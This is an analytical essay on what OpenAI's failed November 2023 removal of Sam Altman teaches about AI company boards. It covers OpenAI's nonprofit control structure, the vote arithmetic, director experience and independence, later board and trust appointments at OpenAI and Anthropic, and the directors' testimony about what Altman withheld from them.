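# Lessons for AI company boards from OpenAI's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman

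## OpenAI's board and the five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Over the next five days, almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman got his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

Two of those three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were known for their concern about serious harm from advanced AI. OpenAI's founders had arranged the company so that directors like them could overrule its investors. Both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have relied on the idea that people with no money at stake can hold an AI company to a public purpose, and the crisis is the best-known test of that idea.

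### A charity in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. According to *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter by former OpenAI staff, law professors and others, the founders did not want AGI to be built by a company like Google, which led the field and answered to shareholders, so they set up a charity with a legal duty to the public.

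The charity raised $130.5 million from donors, which was far too little. Musk left the board in February 2018 and stopped donating. Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders were realising how much computing power advanced models would need and what it would cost (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which could sell investors a limited claim on future profits. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company and set the cap for the first round of investors at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, *OpenAI LP*, 2019). Someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the partnership's obligation to OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense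 of some or all of their financial stake". In the operating agreement of a later subsidiary, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains how OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of a business that other people were paying for. The nonprofit was the sole owner of a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which was the general partner of OpenAI LP. A general partner manages the business, while the limited partners supply money and have little say. OpenAI GP LLC also managed OpenAI LLC, the subsidiary in which Microsoft had its interest. Because the nonprofit's control came from the management contracts, whoever controlled its board controlled everything underneath it, however the profits were divided. Aprill and colleagues infer from a line in a tax filing that the nonprofit's own economic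 interest in OpenAI LLC was 50 percent or less.

At an ordinary startup, venture capital investors usually receive preferred shares and board seats, which give them a say in hiring and firing senior managers. If shareholders dislike what the board does, they can vote its members out. Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis that OpenAI's investors had no such recourse. They had bought only a share of the profits, and the nonprofit that controlled the company had no shareholders. Only the other directors could vote a director off its board.

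Microsoft was in the same position on a far larger scale. It had committed about $13 billion since 2019, much of it as cloud computing. Aprill and colleagues describe it as the owner of 49 percent of OpenAI LLC, while Fan and Nguyen describe an entitlement to up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered a set part of its investment. Either way, it had no vote. Altman (2023) wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that "Microsoft has no board seat and does not control OpenAI." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also called its interest "noncontrolling" that year in an interview reported by GeekWire. The nonprofit's board had the right to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, at which point Microsoft's licences to new technology would stop.

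### What the directors owed, and to whom

A fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Directors of a business corporation owe this duty to the company, which in practice mostly means looking after the shareholders' investment. In a charity, directors must serve the charity's purpose. OpenAI's directors sat on the board of a charity, and Altman told the senators that its "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

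Hedley and colleagues quote *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". In November 2023 these two duties conflicted. A director might believe that the mission required a new chief executive. But if all the researchers left, the charity would lose most of its means of pursuing that mission, so refusing to reinstate Altman could also look like a breach of duty.

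The duty is hard to enforce. Delaware's attorney general can do it, and perhaps California's can too, since OpenAI does much of its business there. Aprill and colleagues doubted that anyone else could sue except a current or former director, and described Delaware as "remarkably hands-off" toward nonprofits.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still appoints the company's directors. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its founding certificate. Delaware law does not specify how much weight each should get. Fan and Nguyen conclude that the public benefit becomes one consideration among several,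 with the board free to decide how much it counts. In 2023, OpenAI's directors did not have to balance these interests, because the mission took priority over the investors.

OpenAI also tried to keep directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions. An independent director is a board member who is not an employee and has no significant financial stake in the company. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of the board could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including any decision about paying investors.

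All this made the board a mission guardian, a body with power to put a company's stated mission ahead of its investors' returns. Formal authority is what directors may do under law, charter or contract, and OpenAI's board had nearly all that a lawyer could have given it. But formal authority doesn't guarantee effective power, which is what directors can do and make last, given how everyone else will respond.

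### Six directors, four votes

The board had six members on the morning of 17 November:

- Sam Altman, co-founder, chief executive since 2019, and before that president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator.
- Greg Brockman, co-founder, OpenAI's president and the chairman of the board.
- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist, who had earlier been a research scientist at Google.
- Adam D'Angelo, independent, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and a former chief technology officer of Facebook, on the board since 2018.
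- Tasha McCauley, independent, a technology entrepreneur who had run GeoSim, a company that makes models of cities, on the board since 2018.
- Helen Toner, independent, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, on the board since 2021.

D'Angelo's independence can be disputed. Quora was developing a chat platform called Poe, which Fan and Nguyen treat as a competitor to OpenAI, though D'Angelo has described it as closer to a collaborator. He met the usual definition of independence because he held no equity in OpenAI and did not work there.

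OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. An article that AIPressRoom reposted adds that directors could remove any fellow director, including the chair, at any time, with or without cause and without notice. Both accounts rely on the original bylaws, so they describe the board's powers in November 2023 only if OpenAI had not changed those rules by then.

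OpenAI's board had six members, so dismissing Altman took four votes. The three independent directors needed one more, and neither Altman nor Brockman was going to supply it. Sutskever, a senior insider, cast the fourth vote, and the independent directors could not have dismissed Altman without him. Several directors had left earlier in 2023, and on a board of eight or nine the same four votes would not have been enough.

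After Altman and Brockman lost their seats, four directors remained, and the three independents could form a majority without Sutskever. They therefore did not formally need his vote when he changed sides three days later.

In its notice of the dismissal, *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, OpenAI (2023) stated that a majority of the board was independent. That was true of the four directors who remained, three of whom were independent, but not of the board that morning, when three of the six directors were.

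### From dismissal to settlement

The board removed Altman on Friday 17 November, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it no longer had confidence in him. It gave no examples, and fuller reasons came out only later. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and the directors said they expected a "seamless transition" while they searched for a permanent successor. Brockman was to step down as chair and keep his job, reporting to the new chief executive, but he resigned the same day. By his account, Murati was the only member of management who had known in advance. Microsoft found out about a minute before the public did.

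By Saturday, investors and employees were demanding that the board take Altman back. News organisations reported that the directors now wanted him and Brockman to return and had agreed in principle to resign, but no deal followed.

On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. He was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, replacing Murati, who returned to her old post.

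On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research laboratory, which Nadella said would work as an independent entity inside the company. The same day, OpenAI staff published a letter that told the board, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They wrote that they might follow the two men to Microsoft, which had assured them that there were jobs for everyone, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had previously sat on OpenAI's board.

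Reported signature counts differ, probably because people kept signing. Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 out of 700 employees, and Fortune gave more than 700 out of roughly 750. The highest reported figure is 745 out of about 770, or 97 percent. Murati, whom the board had put in charge three days earlier, signed, as did Sutskever, who wrote publicly, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." One reason so many people signed was the money they stood to make from a pending share sale.

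OpenAI announced a settlement late on Tuesday 21 November in California (22 November on the east coast). Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither would have a board seat at first. The new board consisted of Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct and rejoined the board after it ended in March 2024.

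On paper, the settlement was a compromise. Altman and Brockman lost their two seats on the six-member board, and all three members of the new board were independent, compared with half of the old one. But the share of independent directors doesn't capture the loss of both safety-minded directors or the choice of a chair whom the staff had asked for by name. Aprill and colleagues, writing within weeks, presumed that the new directors would be friendlier to Altman than their predecessors, and thought it unclear whether the new board could or would want to advance OpenAI's charitable purpose.

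### People, conduct or structure

The signatories of the staff letter mostly blamed the directors themselves. Fan and Nguyen partly agree, though for different reasons. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Fan and Nguyen argue that like-minded directors focused on the far future may have neglected OpenAI's immediate needs. This is a weak explanation of the dismissal, because it took four votes, and two of them came from Sutskever and D'Angelo, whom Fan and Nguyen do not count among the movement's adherents. The charge of inexperience is more serious, because it would explain why the directors seem to have been so unprepared for the response.

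The directors told almost nobody beforehand that they would dismiss Altman, and they gave one vague sentence as a reason. They were reportedly discussing his return within a day, and then appointed someone else. The bylaws let them act without notice but did not require them to proceed this way. The same four people might have done better if they had prepared a successor and given staff an explanation they could weigh. They might still have failed, since any warning would have given Altman time to organise against them.

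Part of the structure worked. Four directors had the votes to dismiss Altman and used them, and no court or shareholder overturned the result. The article that AIPressRoom reposted said the board had arguably functioned as intended, as a body independent of the for-profit company. The board could dismiss a dominant chief executive, which is the strongest check there is, so Fan and Nguyen are not quite right to fault the structure for lacking strong checks. But the board could not make the dismissal last. Aprill and colleagues thought that the directors had been acting responsibly, if press reports of their motives were accurate, and that Altman had built up so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that "he was in charge and not the board".

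If that is right, better directors with a better explanation might still have lost, because the staff could reverse the decision without a vote once they had somewhere else to work, and Microsoft had offered them jobs by Monday. But the directors' inexperience and silence may also explain why so few of the staff hesitated before signing, in which case the episode was not a fair test of the structure.

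## Director experience, stature and board size

OpenAI's staff told the directors in a letter that they were not competent to oversee the company, and many professional advisers on corporate boards agreed. The advisers blamed inexperience, but they treated four different qualities as one, though a director can have some of them without the others.

Experience ordinarily means having run or overseen a large organisation, which involves hiring and firing executives, dealing with investors and approving accounts. Knowledge of AI risk means understanding how advanced models could cause serious harm and how a developer might notice in time. Public stature is a reputation that makes staff, investors and journalists listen. Independence means that the chief executive has little power over a director's job, income or standing.

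The four directors who dismissed Altman had very different mixtures of these:

| Director | Experience of running a company | Knowledge of AI risk | Public stature | Independence from Altman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, former chief technology officer of Facebook | Not his field | High in Silicon Valley | Outside director |
| Tasha McCauley | Former chief executive of GeoSim, a much smaller company | Known for her concern | Low | Outside director |
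| Helen Toner | None | Her profession | Low outside policy research | Outside director |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI | High, from the technical side | Very high among AI researchers | Employee working under Altman |

### The case for seasoned directors

The best version of the inexperience critique is in *OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. Glass Lewis published it on 21 November, when Altman still seemed to be heading for Microsoft. It described the directors' experience as "focused almost entirely on emerging technology risk". It argued that people who understand how a new technology could endanger society don't necessarily understand how a decision that alienates employees and investors could endanger their own organisation. If that is right, the directors failed at the mission too,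 because losing the staff would have left them unable to pursue it.

Glass Lewis accepted that such a board had made sense for a research charity, and even that the directors might have been doing their duty by protecting a "safety first" mission. But it objected that OpenAI had outgrown its directors once ChatGPT turned it into a large business.

On the same day, Anthony Pugliese, the head of the Institute of Internal Auditors, wrote in *Voice of the CEO* that the directors knew the technology and the industry and probably had leadership skills, but had little background in corporate governance (Pugliese, 2023). He wanted directors who knew audit and finance, risk management and regulatory compliance. He also compared OpenAI's four directors with the eight to 20 that he said are common at Silicon Valley firms. But only four directors were left after the dismissal. OpenAI had nine at the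 start of the year, which is within his range.

Two months later, the National Association of Corporate Directors' magazine published a broader complaint, *The OpenAI Governance Crisis* (Bonime-Blanc, 2024). Bonime-Blanc called for "a properly arrayed and diverse board" but said little about experience itself. She argued that Silicon Valley companies tend to let the "grown-ups" in only when they want to sell or list the company, or after a crisis.

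These writers make their living from corporate governance, and two of them published before the crisis was over. Stronger evidence for their view came from a law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed former directors and executives and analysed more than 30,000 documents. According to Legal60's *Lessons From OpenAI*, a commentary for Indian lawyers, the review concluded that the old board had expected Altman's removal to ease internal management problems and had not anticipated that it could destabilise the company. The new board had an interest in this conclusion because it was keeping Altman, but the finding does concern foresight, which the critics said the old board lacked.

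Legal60 attributes the reversal of Altman's removal to the self-governing model, in which a majority-independent board answers to nobody else. It doesn't fault the directors' backgrounds.

The critics also tend to blur the claim that experienced directors would have found a way to dismiss Altman that the staff could accept with the claim that they would have foreseen the revolt and not tried. A board that didn't try would keep the company calm, but it would also leave a popular chief executive in place whatever he had done. Whether that is better governance depends on whether the directors had good grounds for removing him, which can't be judged from their experience alone.

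Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 may have faced an earlier request to remove him. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quoted a press report that a senior scientist who left in 2021 to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. The report relied on three unnamed people familiar with the attempt, which failed. D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever were all directors at the time. If the report is accurate, they had already sat on a board that turned down such a request, so it is hard to see them as novices who reached for the most drastic option first. The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) also said the decision followed months of deliberation.

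### D'Angelo and Sutskever

D'Angelo had much of what the critics wanted, including five years on OpenAI's board. He voted for the dismissal anyway.

All four votes were necessary, so D'Angelo could have withheld his until the directors had a successor ready or a fuller explanation for the staff. He may not have foreseen the revolt, or he may have foreseen it and thought the dismissal was worth the risk. He may also have pressed for more preparation and given way. In any of these cases, having one experienced chief executive among the four didn't change how they carried out the dismissal.

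An advocate of experienced boards could reply that this was the wrong kind of experience, since running a company you founded teaches you little about removing someone else from theirs. I think that is fair, but it makes the recommendation much narrower. OpenAI would have needed a director who had been through a contested change of chief executive, and neither a distinguished technology career nor audit training provides that experience.

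D'Angelo was also the only one of the four who kept his seat, according to The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023). His standing in Silicon Valley may explain this, though McCauley had been a chief executive too and lost her seat. The negotiators may instead have wanted one member of the old board to stay on. One case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Sutskever's role makes it harder to argue that stature would have saved the board. Press accounts disagree about who led the dismissal. Fortune wrote of directors "led by" Sutskever, and The Conversation relayed reports that he had persuaded the three outside directors, while The Week's headline gave Toner the leading part. Either way, the board had the support of one of the most respected scientists in the field, who had co-founded the company and worked with its researchers every day. Yet he and almost all of those researchers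 signed the letter against the board.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of reporting by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey, says the attempt failed because the directors, who had come to distrust Altman, could not convince executives and employees that he should go. Sutskever's reputation could not make up for the lack of reasons that staff could judge for themselves.

Sutskever's reversal also shows why a director's independence should be considered separately from stature. Glass Lewis cited one director's regret as a sign that the board had misjudged the situation, which may be right. But Sutskever was also the only one of the four directors behind the removal who worked at OpenAI, and he stood to lose his laboratory and most of his colleagues if the staff left. The three outside directors accepted a settlement, but none of them publicly disowned the vote. In this very small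 sample, distance from the company did more than stature to keep directors from reversing their position.

### How nine directors became six

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the board's membership from tax filings and announcements. The filing for 2020 lists eight directors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Reid Hoffman (LinkedIn's co-founder), Shivon Zilis (an executive at Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink) and Holden Karnofsky (who ran the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy).

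Karnofsky had joined after his foundation gave OpenAI a $30 million grant. He resigned in autumn 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that September, and Legal60 suggests she may have replaced him. Will Hurd, the former congressman whom the staff later wanted back, had joined in May. With Toner and Hurd, the board had nine members.

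Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd all left in 2023. Hurd left to pursue his political career. Hoffman announced in March that he was stepping down to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded Inflection AI, which made the rival chatbot Pi. But *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that, according to people familiar with the matter, Altman had insisted that Hoffman leave.

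If so, Altman helped create the board that dismissed him. Hoffman had sold LinkedIn to Microsoft and backed the creation of OpenAI's for-profit business, so he might have warned the other directors how Microsoft and the staff would respond. He also came closest, of the board's members, to being the seasoned director the critics later asked for.

The directors could not agree on successors. According to Willison's summary, the board had shrunk to six because its members had been fighting for over a year, partly about who should replace departed directors. According to a press summary in a bibliography compiled by the writer Gwern, directors "disagreed for months" about filling the vacancies. Neither source identifies the candidates or who rejected them.

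The dispute may have been so hard to settle because new directors could have changed whether the board had the votes to dismiss Altman. One new director who shared the outsiders' doubts would have given them four votes on a board of seven, enough to dismiss him without Sutskever. Two new directors loyal to Altman would have made a board of eight and left his opponents one vote short, even with Sutskever. Each side therefore had a reason to block the other's candidates, whether or not the directors thought in those terms.

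A bigger board makes it harder to dismiss a CEO, so the advice to have one isn't neutral. With a board of nine, dismissing Altman would have taken five votes, and there would have been more people to persuade and more who might have warned him. That helps if you think the decision needed more scrutiny, but hurts if you think the main threat is a board that can't act.

A weakness of small boards is that one or two resignations can shift the majority for reasons unrelated to the mission. One of OpenAI's 2023 vacancies arose because of a politician's career plans. A rule about who fills an empty seat, and by when, would address this more directly than a larger board.

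### OpenAI's choices since the crisis

The settlement put people of much greater stature on the board. Bret Taylor had been co-CEO of Salesforce and chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers had been Treasury secretary and president of Harvard. Neither was known for work on AI safety. OpenAI said its full board would have experience "from technology to safety to policy".

In March 2024 OpenAI added three directors to its board: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined that June. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August, and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, in January 2025. Simo later became a senior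 executive of OpenAI, so she stopped being an independent director.

Most of these people had run or advised large institutions. Kolter was the only one whose main work was AI.

Summers left the board in November 2025. Metz (2025), in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*, reported that he was withdrawing from public roles after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He had said two days earlier that he was "deeply ashamed" of the relationship, according to Hutchinson (2025), in *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations*. The Decoder's *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI's board after release of emails* noted that he had been one of the few people directly involved in the company's key decisions about AGI. He left within days because of a scandal unrelated to AI. This risk is greater with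 directors chosen for their reputations, because reputation is much of what they bring.

In July 2026, OpenAI added two bankers to the boards of both the Foundation and the for-profit company. *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理* (康, 2026) describes their careers. David Vélez founded the digital bank Nubank, which has more than 135 million customers, and was earlier a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Robin Vince has run the bank BNY since 2022 and before that spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where his jobs included chief risk officer.

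Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reports that Vince chairs the audit committee, and links the two appointments to OpenAI's efforts to strengthen its governance after the crisis and to its preparations for a stock market listing. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, expected a possible listing in 2027. OpenAI did appoint directors with the audit and risk experience Pugliese wanted, but nearly three years later and with a listing in view. This fits Bonime-Blanc's remark about when technology companies let the grown-ups in.

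Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board that September fits the pattern least. At OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could threaten the people who build them.

Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relays Christiano's reasons for joining OpenAI's board. Christiano wrote that there was a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near term, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it did well. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and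 which makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

Christiano is a safety-minded director with technical standing that neither Toner nor McCauley had. But Toner and McCauley held two of six board seats and needed two allies to dismiss the chief executive. On a much larger board, Christiano would need several more allies.

### Anthropic's choices

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, puts an extra layer between safety-minded people and the boardroom. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company and elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic introduced the first five in 2023, after its board had spent a year searching for and interviewing candidates:

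- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND.
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of the global-health charity Evidence Action.
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the Trust.
- Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center.
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, who went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism.

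Several of them had ties to effective altruism. Robinson's were the most direct, and Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many in the movement follow. By July 2026, only Shah was left.

The trustees who came later are better known and come from older institutions. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Anthropic said it appointed him because AI capabilities and geopolitical risk increasingly overlap. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic announced in January 2026, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of California's Supreme Court. He had also co-led California's working group on frontier AI models. Bahl and Robinson ended their terms at the same time.

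Ben Bernanke followed in July. He chaired the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel prize in economics. Anthropic said he would contribute to its research on how AI is changing the economy. Asianet Newsable reported at the time that the Trust had four members and planned to add a fifth.

CNA reported that Christopher Stubbs joined Anthropic's trust on 21 October. Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* adds that he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology, and that he has written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI. It says he filled one of two vacancies and lists Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke as his fellow trustees, but not Cuéllar.

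Anthropic's board has also gained experienced executives. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data-software company Confluent, and then Reed Hastings, who ran Netflix for over 25 years and has sat on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. Anthropic cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society.

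Chris Liddell, a White House official in Donald Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised his record of helping organisations get technology, public service and governance right "when the stakes are highest". Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April, and Anthropic said his appointment gave directors appointed by the Trust a majority. Kreps left the board on 22 May.

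Anthropic did not present any of these choices as a response to OpenAI's crisis, but they address nearly every criticism of OpenAI's old board. For example, it would be hard to accuse Hastings or Bernanke of lacking the competence to oversee a large institution.

### The costs of stature

Ewan Kingston, a business-ethics professor, thought that foreign policy and economic disruption seemed well represented in the Trust's membership before Stubbs joined. He was less sure about loss of control, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers can't correct. In October, the blogger Zvi wrote more bluntly in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

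According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic wants the Trust to have five members from fields like AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The later trustees cover AI safety much less well than the other three fields. KSL reported from the October filing for Anthropic's listing that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell.

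These choices can be reasonably defended. Narasimhan runs a company that can't sell a drug until regulators accept the evidence that it is safe, which is probably better preparation for judging a model release than most executives have. Directors can also hire technical advisers. And people can be concerned about AI risk without having worked on it. Kingston notes that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

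A director who can't assess a safety claim has to rely on somebody who can, and the people with the most information usually work for the company. So even famous directors who aren't timid may defer to management. They also tend to be busy. Vince, Vélez and Narasimhan all run large companies while serving on these boards, which leaves them less time for difficult questions about model evaluations. Toner had far less stature than any of them, but studying AI was her job.

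Directors with experience in the technology industry usually also have business interests there. Hoffman's stake in Inflection AI gave Altman a respectable reason to want him gone. D'Angelo's chat platform, Poe, led critics to question his independence. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, around the time he became OpenAI's chairman. None of this proves that any of them acted improperly, but it does mean that few experienced directors are free of conflicts, and that a rule against holding the company's shares won't catch most of those conflicts.

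Critics of these appointments tend to underrate how much a prominent trustee's resignation would hurt the company. If Bernanke left Anthropic's Trust and said that the company was ignoring a serious danger, investors and governments would pay attention. Toner and McCauley could make no comparable threat in November 2023. To use that threat, though, a trustee has to find out about the danger, understand it and be willing to go public. Christiano was well placed to find and understand such dangers when he was a trustee, and he now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation.

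## What the board knew and what it told staff and investors

Outside directors usually learn what is happening in a company from its chief executive. OpenAI's directors came to believe that Sam Altman was misleading them, and they had few ways to check what he told them. When they dismissed him, they gave staff and investors almost no information to judge the decision by.

Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned the charitable mission he had helped fund, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Jurors watched recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Murati. On 18 May they found that Musk had sued too late. They did not decide whether Altman had been honest with his board, so no court has accepted or rejected the former directors' testimony.

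### What the directors say Altman kept from them

Toner's best-known complaint, made in an interview, is that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated it at the trial, where she said she hadn't been surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She took this as a sign that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him.

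Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that all the directors had voiced "extreme concern" about the launch of ChatGPT. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes that she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she had reasons to help his case. But she and Toner agree that the board wasn't told about the launch beforehand. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers gave OpenAI's answer in The Economist in May 2024, writing that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair point about whether the launch seemed worth reporting to the board, but they didn't claim that anyone had reported it.

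If the launch was a failure of oversight, the whole board shared responsibility for it, including Reid Hoffman, despite his business experience. None of the directors got Altman to report to them reliably.

The directors learned by accident that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund. At a dinner, other founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's investors. He emailed the board to find out, and Toner testified that the directors learned of Altman's ownership in the exchange that followed. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) published this part of her deposition. She objected that Altman had been presented to the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said in 2024 that his ownership had been a temporary arrangement and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

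McCauley confirmed in her deposition, also among Heath's extracts, that six incidents had contributed to the decision. Several of them involve the deployment safety board, an internal body that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review models before release. In her account, Altman:

- dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to OpenAI's board;
- told directors that the safety board had approved all three of a set of enhancements to GPT-4;
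- did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the safety board's review;
- did not tell directors about ChatGPT before its release;
- falsely reported McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board;
- falsely said that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, did not need the safety board's review.

A lawyer read out the list and McCauley agreed to each item, so the wording is mostly the lawyer's.

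The last item has the best support. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reported that Murati, to whom Altman had made the statement, testified that it was false. McCauley said she had seen screenshots "to that effect", and Sutskever described the incident in a memo to the directors, but his information and screenshots came from Murati. Three people have sworn to this incident, but as far as the evidence shows, only Murati knew about it first-hand.

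### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo in autumn 2023 after the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. On its first page, he wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in an email set to disappear, because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions about him] disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

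OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever how he had checked the memo's claims, and for the most part he hadn't. The memo said that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, but he never asked Lightcap. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham has publicly denied that the firm fired Altman. The memo also said that Brockman had essentially been fired from the payments company Stripe. Sutskever had heard that from Murati too, and he never asked Brockman about it.

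Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. The memo named several people the directors might want to talk to. Sutskever recalled no discussion with the other directors about approaching these people, and when Eddy asked why he hadn't approached them himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

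None of this shows that the memo was wrong. Sutskever said he had learned nothing since that changed his view, only that second-hand knowledge "is an invitation for further investigation". That answer carries some weight because he still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But much of the case against Altman depended on one executive, and the directors didn't test it when they could have.

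Sutskever also said that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left. He was therefore not neutral, and the directors should have treated his memo as an accusation that someone else needed to check.

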